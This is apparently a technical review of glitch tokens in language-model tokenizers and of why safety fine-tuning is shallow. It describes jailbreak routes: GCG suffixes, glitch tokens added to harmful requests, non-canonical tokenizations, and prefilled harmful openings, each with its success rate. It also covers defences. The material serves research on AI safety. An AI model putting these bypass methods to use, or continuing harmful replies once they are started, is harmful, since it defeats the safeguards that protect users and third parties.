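GlitchMiner searches for tokens that give the model's prediction high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread across several tokens. The entropy is 0.17 if the model gives the right token 97% and three others 1% each, but 1.39 if it gives four tokens 25% each. The search uses gradients in much the same way as GCG. From its current token, it estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest neighbours, computes the true value for the 8 highest estimates and moves to the token with the highest entropy. Keeping to close neighbours avoids the misleading long-distance estimates in the toy example of GCG. GlitchMiner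 confirms a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in each of three differently worded prompts.

On average across ten models, 612 of GlitchMiner's first 1,000 candidates were glitch tokens, 10.5% more than with the best earlier method. Searching by entropy can still miss glitch tokens when a model is confident in a wrong answer, because its entropy is then low. ChatGPT, for example, reliably gave the wrong answer "distribute" over many attempts.

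Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, found that glitch tokens produce unusual patterns of activity inside the model, especially in the later layers, and trained a classifier on a small labelled sample to recognise them. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these detection methods, GlitchQuiz, which goes back to testing behaviour. It is built around the same three tasks as GlitchHunter but has a wider range of questions.

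### Why the counts differ so much

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran the three GlitchQuiz tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten open models. Between 11.86% and 19.50% of the entries failed at least one task, far more than the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo had called under-trained. The following table divides the failures in four of the models by type.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.8 27B | Mistral 7B |
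|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 128,256 | 128,256 | 248,320 | 32,000 |
| Failed to repeat | 11,733 | 10,049 | 16,884 | 3,058 |
| Repeated but misspelled | 4,846 | 3,439 | 6,822 | 1,342 |
| Failed only the count | 5,447 | 2,390 | 5,745 | 1,840 |
| All failures | 22,026 | 15,878 | 29,451 | 6,240 |
| Share of vocabulary | 17.17% | 12.38% | 11.86% | 19.50% |

Part of the gap comes from the ordinary trouble models have with counting letters. A model reads tokens, not letters, so it can know a word well and still miscount its letters. Across the ten models, 15–29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting task. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, but the larger one had less than half as many of these counting-only failures and only 14% fewer repetition failures. Counting therefore seems to depend more on a model's general ability than repetition does.

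Tang and colleagues reply that the models counted at least 80–88% of their vocabularies correctly, so the errors are mostly specific to certain tokens. That is true, but it doesn't show that poor training caused the errors. Long tokens, for example, would be harder to count even if the models had seen them often.

Without the counting and spelling tasks, 7–10% of each vocabulary still fails. Much of this remaining difference probably comes from how strict the tests are. In GlitchQuiz, the model always writes its most probable token, and a single wrong byte counts as a failure. If the correct token has a 40% probability and a wrong one has 45%, the model fails, although 40% is far above Land and Bartolo's limit of 1%. GlitchQuiz also covers pieces of characters that Land and Bartolo excluded. A model that turns "bsite" into "website" also fails to repeat the token, even if it has seen "bsite"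 thousands of times inside longer strings.

The effect is extreme for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens. In the chat version, Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens, while Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, counted 4,743. Both glitch-token counts come from a single repetition prompt, but Fan and colleagues also began the model's answer ("Here is the repeated string:"), which may account for some of the difference.

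The number of glitch tokens found depends on the test used, so comparing figures from different papers can't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking. Fan and colleagues applied one test to two versions of Mistral 7B and found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the decrease to larger and broader training data.

The evidence for glitch tokens in the newest closed models is anecdotal. Tang and colleagues write that they persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their source for GPT-6 is a user's bug report about endless repetition. Their source for Opus 5 is the forum post about unfinished messages, which describes a different fault.

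### Preventing and removing glitch tokens

The simplest remedy is to check the tokenizer before training the model. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that resembles the model's training data, and processing text identically when building the tokenizer, training the model and running it. They also recommend converting every token to text and back to find unreachable ones, then looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. Such checks require few resources and have already led to corrections. Google's Gemma team, for example, made one after Land and Bartolo reported a fault with HTML tags. For finished models, the testing program garak includes a check that prompts a model to repeat known glitch tokens. This check doesn't remove the bad tokens it finds, and developers can't replace a trained model's vocabulary without further training.

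An alternative is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer produces smaller tokens that are more familiar to the model. Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8 27B, removing the last merge of every glitch token. This fixed 40.73% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of the normal ones. Since normal tokens are far more numerous, the share of failing tokens rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

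The damage occurs because merge rules build on one another. "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens and the model fails the tests on it. Deleting more rules per token caused more damage.

### Repairs inside the model

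Three methods change the model rather than the tokenizer. GlitchProber, the earliest, finds neurons that are active for at least 99% of normal tokens or inactive for at least 99%. When a glitch token makes one of these neurons behave differently, GlitchProber moves its activation back towards the normal range. Zhang and colleagues reported an average repair rate of 50.06% across five models. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the method reduced one model's score on school maths problems, with Yi-6B falling from 40.71 to 11.22.

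GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced together with GlitchQuiz, rewrites the faulty embeddings without any training. In the version they later used for comparison, it blends a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours and keeps the result only if the model's behaviour improves. It was originally meant to reduce unsafe replies to requests that contain glitch tokens.

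GlitchCleaner trains a small addition to the network. For a weight matrix W in one of the later layers, it uses

W′ = W + λ (α/r) AB

A has r = 4 columns, B has r = 4 rows, and α is a scaling factor, also 4. λ is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise. When λ is 0, the model runs unchanged. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A and B together have 32,768 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. Fan and colleagues trained A and B on glitch tokens paired with the correct answers and reported that this repaired 86.88% of them on average. However, they used the same prompts for training and testing, so the model may partly have learned the answers to those prompts.

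### GlitchPatch, worked through one token

GlitchPatch replaces each known glitch token in the tokenizer's normal output with other tokens that spell the same text, leaving the tokenizer and the model unchanged. For example, it splits "rastructure" into smaller tokens when it appears as a separate token, but doesn't alter "Infrastructure", which has its own token. The difficulty is choosing the right replacement sequence. Splitting glitch tokens into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54% of them in the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it.

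The method first lists the ways to spell "rastructure" with tokens that pass all three basic tests. There can be many, so it gives each one a rough score, with lower scores being better:

J = Σ f(token) + 0.5 × Σ f(neighbouring pair) + 0.02 × added tokens

Here f is the share of three extra questions about a token or pair that the model gets wrong. If the model makes no mistakes on "ra" or "structure" but gets one of the three questions about the pair wrong, the score for "ra" + "structure" is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.02 = 0.19. The splits and results in the table below, including this one, are illustrative.

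The eight splits with the lowest scores go on to fuller testing. Each must pass one check per task. Twelve further questions then compare the split with the original token, and the result is its utility:

U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed before − 0.02 × added tokens/8

"Fixed" is the number of questions the model got wrong with the original token and now gets right, and "broken" is the reverse. Suppose the model answered 4 of the 12 questions correctly with the original "rastructure".

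| Split | J | Passes the checks | Fixed | Broken | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ra + structure | 0.19 | yes | 7 | 0 | 0.58 |
| r + a + structure | 0.21 | yes | 8 | 1 | 0.16 |
| rast + ructure | 1.02 | no | – | – | – |

The three-token split corrects more answers, but it also makes the model fail one of the four questions it used to get right, which lowers the split's utility by 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. GlitchPatch therefore picks "ra" + "structure", whose utility is above the required minimum of 0.05. This split must then pass four new questions. If it does, GlitchPatch stores the replacement in a table. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, so that no split passes by luck after repeated attempts.

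When a user's message arrives, the software only has to look up each token in the table. Preparing the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 graphics cards. Developers have to prepare a new table whenever they change the model or its tokenizer.

### How the repairs compare

Tang and colleagues tested the four methods on the same ten models. The slowdown in the table also comes from their measurements. The slowdown figure for GlitchPatch is based on the assumption that one request in ten contains a token that GlitchPatch replaces.

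| Method | What it changes | Fix rate when introduced | Mean fix rate on ten models | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity of selected neurons | 50.06% | 24.63% | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | – | 58.39% | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Small added matrices | 86.88% | 70.73% | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 85.10% | under 0.1% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model. Its margin over GlitchCleaner, the best rival, averaged 14.37 percentage points and ranged from 5.38 on GLM-4.7 to 23.94 on a DeepSeek model. But its developers ran the comparison, and both rivals with published fix rates did worse than in their own papers. Different models, a broader definition of glitch tokens and less careful tuning could each explain some of that. Implementation certainly affects the measured speed. Fan and colleagues' simple version of GlitchProber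 cut Llama 2's output from 66.30 to 11.82 tokens per second, a far greater slowdown than 9%.

Tang and colleagues also report that GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens, but this follows from its design, since the table contains only glitch tokens. In a more informative test on the ordinary words near a repaired token, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

The method cannot repair glitch tokens that have no usable alternative spelling. In Qwen3.8, these were 5% of the glitch tokens, mostly short pieces and single bytes. A token that passes the three tests can still cause errors in other tasks. The researchers tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models in questions about named things, sentences to copy and unfinished computer code. GlitchPatch raised the average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, which left about a third of the answers wrong. GlitchCleaner reached 57.9%.

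The repair made almost no difference on standard benchmarks, where only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases across the ten models, and the result improved in five and worsened in two. Most users will rarely notice a glitch token unless their work depends on copying an unusual name or identifier exactly.

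## Whether tokenizer anomalies weaken safety training

Geiping and colleagues saw glitch tokens as a security problem, though for most users they are a minor nuisance. In their abstract, the researchers trace many of the attacks they studied to training models on code and to the glitch tokens that remain in common vocabularies. If glitch tokens contribute much to these attacks, developers could make their models noticeably safer by removing these tokens from the tokenizer, which is far easier than improving safety fine-tuning.

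A related anomaly occurs when ordinary text is split into ordinary tokens at an unusual place, so that the model receives "low" as "lo" and "w". Researchers have tested whether glitch tokens or unusual splits make a model's refusals less reliable.

### Glitch tokens in the attack strings

The claim about glitch tokens rests on a frequency count. Geiping and colleagues pooled the strings from all their attack runs and looked at which tokens came up most often. Among the longer tokens in the Llama 2 strings, they picked out five as glitch tokens:

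- Mediabestanden, Dutch for "media files"
- oreferrer, the end of "noreferrer", a setting for web links
- springframework, the name of a Java programming framework
- WorldCat, a library catalogue
- Webachiv, a misspelling of the German for "web archive"

The team found the tokens as a by-product of the attacks, without searching the tokenizer for oddities. As far as the team knew, nobody had reported glitch tokens in Llama's vocabulary before.

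Glitch tokens recur in adversarial strings more often than chance would explain. The paper's tables contain six ASCII strings that make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 either swear or end its reply, and three of them include the glitch token Webachiv. A random string of 16 ASCII tokens would include it about once in 1,600 tries. But the three strings without Webachiv work just as well, since all six have an attack success rate of 100%. The paper also notes glitch tokens in a much weaker string.

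It is less clear that all five are glitch tokens in the usual sense. Land and Bartolo found 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2, and the examples they print include Mediabestanden and oreferrer, a leftover of merging. The printed examples don't include springframework, WorldCat or Webachiv. Those three could still be among the rest of the 20, though springframework, at least, must be common in Java code. Geiping and colleagues seem to have used the term more loosely, for any long string that got a vocabulary entry because it was repeated in scraped web pages. Such a token can still have a good embedding.

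A token might also recur because of how GCG selects candidates. GCG shortlists tokens by the dot product of their embeddings with the gradient, which favours long embeddings. Under-trained tokens tend to have short embeddings, whose dot product with any gradient is close to zero, so this bias should make them less likely to recur. The shortlist holds only the best 1% or so of the ASCII tokens at each position, and a token with a very short embedding would seldom be included. If Mediabestanden and oreferrer have short embeddings, they must have been unusually useful to be chosen so often. If their embeddings are of normal length, the model has probably learned more about them than the term "under-trained" suggests.

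Banning the glitch tokens and rerunning the optimiser would test whether the attacks become less effective without them. Geiping and colleagues report no such run, only the ban on code tokens. The closest substitute is the set of tokens without letters, which excludes all five named glitch tokens. A string from this set extracted system prompts with a success rate of 80.24%, compared with 69.13% and 72.87% for two ASCII strings. The refund attack seemed to need letters, but several strings of ordinary words and symbols succeeded without any of the five tokens.

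So an optimiser doesn't need these tokens, but the restricted sets can't rule out a role for every badly trained token. The non-Latin set is a poor control because one of Llama 2's confirmed under-trained tokens is a Serbian word in Cyrillic. Llama 2 also uses single-byte tokens to spell characters missing from its vocabulary, and some of them hardly ever occur in normal text. Geiping and colleagues left byte tokens out of their main chart. Byte tokens are overrepresented in the version that includes them, and the team found them hard to interpret.

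The paper is inconsistent about how much glitch tokens matter. Its abstract names them as a cause of many attacks, but the caption to its examples of strings that end a reply describes the highlighted mechanisms, which include glitch tokens, as never necessary. The caption fits the evidence better. Auditing a tokenizer is still worthwhile, since a model has no practical need to store "Mediabestanden" as one token, but an optimiser would probably soon find other attacks.

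### Harmful requests with a glitch token added

An optimised string contains many tokens, so the effect of any one is hard to measure. A simpler test is to add a single glitch token to a harmful request and see whether the model still refuses. Tang and colleagues did this in an appendix to the GlitchPatch paper, with Mistral 7B, Qwen3.8 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each model, they wrote 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a randomly chosen glitch token from those they had found in that model. They used greedy decoding and capped replies at 64 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra judged whether each reply was unsafe, and agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled replies.

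On average, 23.4% of the replies were unsafe. The rate was 30.9% for Mistral, 22.1% for Qwen and 17.3% for Llama. In a repeat of the test with GlitchPatch switched on, the average fell to 6.1%.

The requests were identical in both conditions, so neither their topic nor the odd word in the middle can explain the difference of 17 percentage points. GlitchPatch also doesn't select replacements for refusals, because it chooses them only by how well the model repeats, spells and counts them. Some of the remaining 6.1% comes from tokens that GlitchPatch could not repair. If those tokens still produced unsafe replies at the old rate, they would account for a little over half of it, and the rate for requests with repaired tokens would be about 3%.

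However, the appendix doesn't give the rate of unsafe replies to the same requests without a glitch token, which is needed to support the causal claim. If that rate were 5%, glitch tokens would make refusals much less reliable, and GlitchPatch would almost restore them. If it were 23%, glitch tokens would have no effect, and splitting a word into more tokens would make the models more cautious. The first explanation is much more plausible for models with safety training, but the published figures fit both. Testing an ordinary but irrelevant word in the same place would also help.

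Other studies can't supply the missing rate for plain requests, because that rate depends too much on which requests a study uses. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) scored replies from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a full and relevant one. With normally tokenized requests and no attack, three models averaged about 0.02 on one set of harmful requests and between 0.22 and 0.27 on another.

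In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, an earlier paper by much the same team, Tang and colleagues reported a far higher average unsafe rate of 96.36%, which their embedding repair, GlitchEdit, cut to 2.87%. The GlitchPatch paper describes its 23.4% as reproducing the earlier findings, although it is only about a quarter as high. The difference may be partly due to the choice of tokens. The later test drew glitch tokens at random, while the earlier one used what its abstract calls "straightforward exploitation methods", which may have involved more than adding a random token. Whatever the cause, 23.4% is the better estimate of the unsafe rate when a glitch token ends up in a request by accident.

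The earlier paper also reports that the effect carries over to models with different tokenizers. This counts against the idea that badly trained embeddings cause it, because a string that is one glitch token in the first model will often be several ordinary tokens in the second. Some odd strings are single tokens in several vocabularies, because developers build tokenizers from similar web pages. For other strings, the effect must come from the text itself or from how the researchers used it.

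Comparing the four repair methods is another way to check whether unsafe replies come simply from the model's failure to read a token. If they do, a method that repairs more tokens should also prevent more unsafe replies. The next table shows averages across the three models in the safety test. A token counts as repaired if it passes all three GlitchQuiz tasks afterward.

| Method | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe replies | Reduction in unsafe replies |
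|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 23.4% | – |
| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% | 9% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% | 33% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% | 62% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% | 74% |

GlitchCleaner taught the models to read more of the glitch tokens than GlitchEdit did, yet it prevented only about half as many unsafe replies. The same pattern occurs in all three models, so it is unlikely to be noise. A likely reason is that GlitchCleaner trains a model to give correct answers about the tokens but leaves their faulty embeddings unchanged, while GlitchEdit replaces an embedding with a blend of normal ones. Giving the rest of the network a normal input seems to matter more than teaching the model to spell the token. GlitchEdit's developers also designed it to reduce unsafe replies, so it may have an advantage unrelated to embeddings.

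### The same text in different tokens

A vocabulary nearly always allows tokenizations of a text besides the canonical one. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary. The toy vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest" allows three ways to write "low" and four ways to write "est" with the end mark, so "lowest" has 12 tokenizations. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text, so a full sentence has too many to list.

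Geh and colleagues measure how unusual a tokenization is by counting the new tokens one must insert to turn the canonical tokenization into it, without counting the old tokens deleted.

| Tokenization of "lowest" | Distance from canonical |
|---|---|
| low + est with end mark | 0 |
| lo + w + est with end mark | 2 |
| low + e + s + t + end mark | 4 |
| l + o + w + e + s + t + end mark | 7 |

They first tested whether models still understand text in this form. They wrote 15 multiple-choice questions at three levels of difficulty, each with four answers, and sampled 128 tokenizations of each question at every distance. They took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. The models were small versions of Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion).

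Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew, and tokenizations close to the canonical one did little harm, even though almost none of these sequences had appeared in training. The experiment used only fifteen questions, so it is weak evidence of how fast understanding declines. Tang and colleagues also cite several studies, including Zheng, Liu and others (2025), in which models tolerated unusual tokenization or even did better with it.

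A model can probably do this because ordinary text already varies a good deal. A tokenizer may split the same word differently when it is capitalized, follows a bracket instead of a space, or contains a typo. To predict what comes next, the model has to learn that these different sequences mean much the same thing. Models get more of this practice in some languages than in others. The title of Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) reports that models are not equally robust across languages. Results from English questions may therefore be too optimistic for languages with less training data.

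Geh and colleagues tested unusual tokenizations of the same text in jailbreaks, in prompt injection and against separate safety classifiers. These tokenizations generally made the safeguards less reliable, though the size of the effect varied between models.

The attack poses little practical danger when people use a model through a website. It requires direct control over the token numbers, which typing doesn't give, and finding a good tokenization requires the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. People who run an open model on their own computers have both. But as Geiping and colleagues note, they can also fine-tune the model to remove its safety training, so unusual tokenization gives them little they didn't already have. The result is more interesting for what it suggests about safety training.

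Operators who accept token numbers from outside can turn them into text and tokenize the text again. Geh and colleagues point out that this would solve the problem completely only if every token had its own distinct text. In Gemma 2, for example, two tokens stand for the letter "q". The researchers count 8,381 such conflicting pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Llama 3's count is more than twice the size of its vocabulary, which is possible because one token can belong to many pairs. If about 790 tokens all turned into the same text, they would form roughly 310,000 pairs. Fragments of characters could well do this, because software usually displays any fragment it can't decode as the same replacement symbol.

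### Incomplete tokens

These fragments, called incomplete tokens, are a third kind of anomaly. In UTF-8, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, while many other characters take two to four. Many tokenizers apply byte-pair encoding to the bytes and ignore character boundaries. The Chinese characters 中, 上 and 不, for example, all start with the same two bytes and differ only in the third. Those two bytes occur together so often that a tokenizer may give them a token of their own. This token could be the start of any of 64 characters, and the next token determines which.

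Glitch tokens are usually rare in the training data, but an incomplete token can be very common and still cause problems, because its meaning depends on its neighbour. Two incomplete tokens may each occur millions of times but almost never together. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies such unlikely pairs as a weakness of these tokenizers. Tang and colleagues list this paper, too, among the studies in which models coped with a different tokenization or benefited from it. That makes sense, since a different tokenization can keep the bytes of each character together.

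Land and Bartolo found no incomplete tokens in Llama 2 apart from its single-byte tokens. In other models, some failures in the GlitchPatch tests come from incomplete tokens, because the tests require the model to list and count bytes when a token doesn't form valid text. Few people could do that either, so these failures reveal little about safety. Incomplete tokens are better evidence that tokenizers can make a model misread text than that they can make it ignore its safety training.

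### Failure to understand, or a gap in safety training

An anomaly in the input could lead to an unsafe reply in two ways. The model may misread the request and not notice that it is harmful, or it may read the request correctly but not refuse because its safety training contained no examples in that form. If the model misreads the request, its answers should be vague or irrelevant, and unsafe replies should become more common as its understanding gets worse. If the gap is in the safety training, its answers should be relevant, and they should become less useful once the model can no longer follow the text.

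For unusual tokenization, the evidence favours a gap in safety training over misreading as the explanation. Geh and colleagues scored a reply highly only if it answered the request, so a confused model would have scored close to zero. On the request they studied most closely, Llama 3's score rose and then fell as the tokenization became more unusual. They suggest that the fall reflects the gradual loss of meaning seen in their multiple-choice test. OLMo 2 seemed to retain meaning better, and its score kept rising. These results come from a single request, and the explanation for the curves was proposed afterwards, but misreading alone would not produce this pattern.

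They attribute the gap to the amount of training data. Pretraining uses so much text that a model learns to understand text in many tokenizations it has rarely or never seen. Safety fine-tuning uses comparatively little text, all of it in canonical form, so refusal generalizes to fewer tokenizations than understanding does. They conclude that developers may have to build safety into pretraining.

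The GlitchPatch result seems to contradict this, because GlitchPatch also gives the model a non-canonical tokenization, yet unsafe replies became rarer. But its change is much smaller. GlitchPatch alters one word, adds at most eight tokens and uses only splits that the model is known to handle, while Geh and colleagues could recut the whole request. A non-canonical tokenization is evidently not enough to weaken a refusal. The effect seems to depend on how far the whole input is from anything in the safety training.

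Glitch tokens are harder to classify, because models clearly misread them. When Tang and colleagues asked five models about things whose names contained a glitch token, only 43.7% of the answers were relevant. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but without the space the name became a glitch token and the model described a game about building forts. In a harmful request, however, the glitch token is normally not the harmful part. The model can still read the other words, and a person could easily refuse a request for a weapon that contained one unknown word.

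The misreading also seems to stay fairly local. Tang and colleagues measured how well ten models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token. Replacing the glitch token reduced the prediction error by only 3.8% on average and hardly affected answers to questions about the neighbouring words. A small disturbance could still overturn a refusal that was already close to failing, but that would fit an unsafe rate of 23.4% better than one of 96%. Together with the reversed order of GlitchCleaner and GlitchEdit, this suggests that misreading is not the full explanation for glitch tokens either. The evidence is weaker than for unusual tokenization, though, because the judge recorded whether a reply was unsafe, not whether it answered the request, and the replies were too short to show much.

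An experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly. BPE-dropout, an existing training method, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, so the model is trained on the same word split in many ways. Developers could use it during safety fine-tuning alone. If the model then refused harmful requests in tokenizations it had not been trained on, the problem would be that safety training had covered too few tokenizations, and there would be less reason to move safety into pretraining. If it learned to refuse only in the tokenizations it had been trained on, Geh and colleagues would have a stronger case.

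## Why safety fine-tuning gives way inside the model

The tokenizer experiments suggest that refusal generalizes to fewer inputs than understanding does, but they only compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Other researchers have studied what safety fine-tuning and adversarial suffixes change inside the model, and have proposed three main explanations for jailbreaks. Fine-tuning may affect little beyond the first words of a reply, a suffix may crowd out the request just as the model prepares to answer, or refusal may depend on a simple pattern of internal activity that a suffix can suppress. All three explain jailbreaks better than they explain how Geiping and colleagues made Llama 2 produce random digits, because nobody had asked that model for anything harmful.

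### Safety training in the first few tokens

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat starts 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a model's safety comes from such phrases by inserting them at the start of replies from the pretrained Llama 2, which has no safety training. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the replies harmful without an inserted phrase, but only 2.1% when they began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

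People who write that they cannot help with something rarely go on to help, and a pretrained model has learned this pattern. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model look safe just by making refusal phrases likely at the start of a reply. To find out whether real chat models work this way, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and pretrained versions of a model at each position in a harmful reply. Both versions received the same request and the same part of the reply, then predicted the next token. If P(v) is the probability that the chat version gives to token v, and Q(v) is the probability from the pretrained version, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

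D = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The divergence is 0 if the two versions' predictions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the chat version gives them 99% and 1% and the pretrained version gives them 30% and 70%, the divergence is 1.14. If the chat version later gives them 90% and 10% and the pretrained version gives them 88% and 12%, the divergence is only 0.002.

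In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest. The researchers call this pattern shallow safety alignment. It implies that a chat model behaves much like its pretrained version once a harmful reply is under way. When a reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 Chat continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%. This is why GCG can succeed by targeting only a short, agreeable opening.

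Shallow alignment may also explain why further training undoes safety so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens of a reply. The team then repeated the training with a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to the first five tokens. At the end of training, 4.6% of replies were harmful, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Fine-tuning on harmless summaries of conversations also raised the rate, to 23.4%, but with the penalty it was only 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. These results are good evidence that the first tokens matter a great deal, though they don't show that safety training has no effect later in a reply.

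### Why training changes so little after the opening

Part of the cause is that people who write example replies to harmful requests refuse from the start, since it would be odd to write half a dangerous answer and then decline to finish it. The training data therefore has few examples of stopping partway through. Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap because it scores replies the model itself produces. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful reply that training could penalize.

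Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Once a pretrained model has the beginning of a refusal, it can already predict the rest fairly well, so it has less left to learn from training on those later tokens. In supervised training, if the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. An opening token with a probability of 2% has a gradient of −0.98, while a later token with a probability of 95% has one of only −0.05.

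Autoregressive consistency is a language model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has started. Researchers measured it using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, in both the refusals and the harmful answers. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a limited number of small training steps leaves the predictions for later tokens close to those of the pretrained model.

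The theorem assumes that the later probabilities come close to 1, but the measured averages were nearer 0.5. At 0.5, the gradient is −0.5, which is weaker than at the opening but not negligible. The theorem therefore explains a smaller change in later tokens better than it explains almost no change.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also blame weak gradients at later positions. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction. This argument is harder to assess, because a language model uses the same weights at every position. Their measurements do confirm the basic pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later on.

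Bach and colleagues tried to locate the unfinished training by looking for tokens to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. They found about 45 such tokens at each early position in harmful contexts and 30 in ordinary ones, compared with 35 and 25 later in the reply. This is weak evidence of incomplete learning. Probabilities add up to 1, so if two models differ, each must assign a higher probability to some tokens than the other does. Most of the tokens were punctuation or formatting, and they were most numerous at the start of the reply, where safety training had the greatest effect.

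Lowering the scores of these tokens as the model wrote its reply cut the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little effect on most tests of general ability. But it also raised the KL divergence to between 6 and 10 throughout the reply. A change this large may have blocked attacks for reasons unrelated to which tokens the method selected.

### Training models to recover

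If safety training is too shallow, the obvious remedy is to teach models to refuse partway through a reply. Qi and colleagues wrote training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. For a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, training raises the probability

π(r | x, first k tokens of h)

In half of the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The team further trained Llama 2 Chat on 256 such examples. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own original answers. The next table shows the share of attacks that produced harmful replies.

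| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little of its usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training nearly eliminated the attacks it was designed for but only halved GCG's success rate on HEx-PHI, which suggests that a suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening. When Bach and colleagues tested the same remedy, GCG's success rate fell much further, from 51.0% to 1.6%. However, the 51.0% has a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so the attack's success varied widely even before the extra training.

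Deeper safety training is less reliable when the harmful part of a reply is longer than in the training examples. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models on replies that already contained up to 2,500 harmful tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B with the deeper training refused to continue in 47–61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. The improvement was also fragile, as 50 steps of training on harmless instructions reduced refusals after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

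Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text can also turn a reply harmful when it appears later, even after a long refusal. They therefore trained Llama 2 Chat to recover from harmful passages at different positions, choosing for each example the position where the model was most likely to continue the harmful answer. With passages of 100 tokens, 5.9% of these attacks still succeeded, compared with 34.3% after training like that of Qi and colleagues. The two methods performed about equally when the harmful text came at the start of the reply, at 21.2% and 20.9%. GCG's success rate on another benchmark fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, but that comparison didn't include a model given the same amount of ordinary extra safety training.

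Changing the order of the training examples can also deepen safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, over a whole reply, training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method.

Developers could instead use the opening's influence, as Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *ShallowDefend*. Their models assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision, which a simple program can check because the training conversations are labelled. Forcing the model to write "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, even before training, which supports the idea that the opening determines much of what follows.

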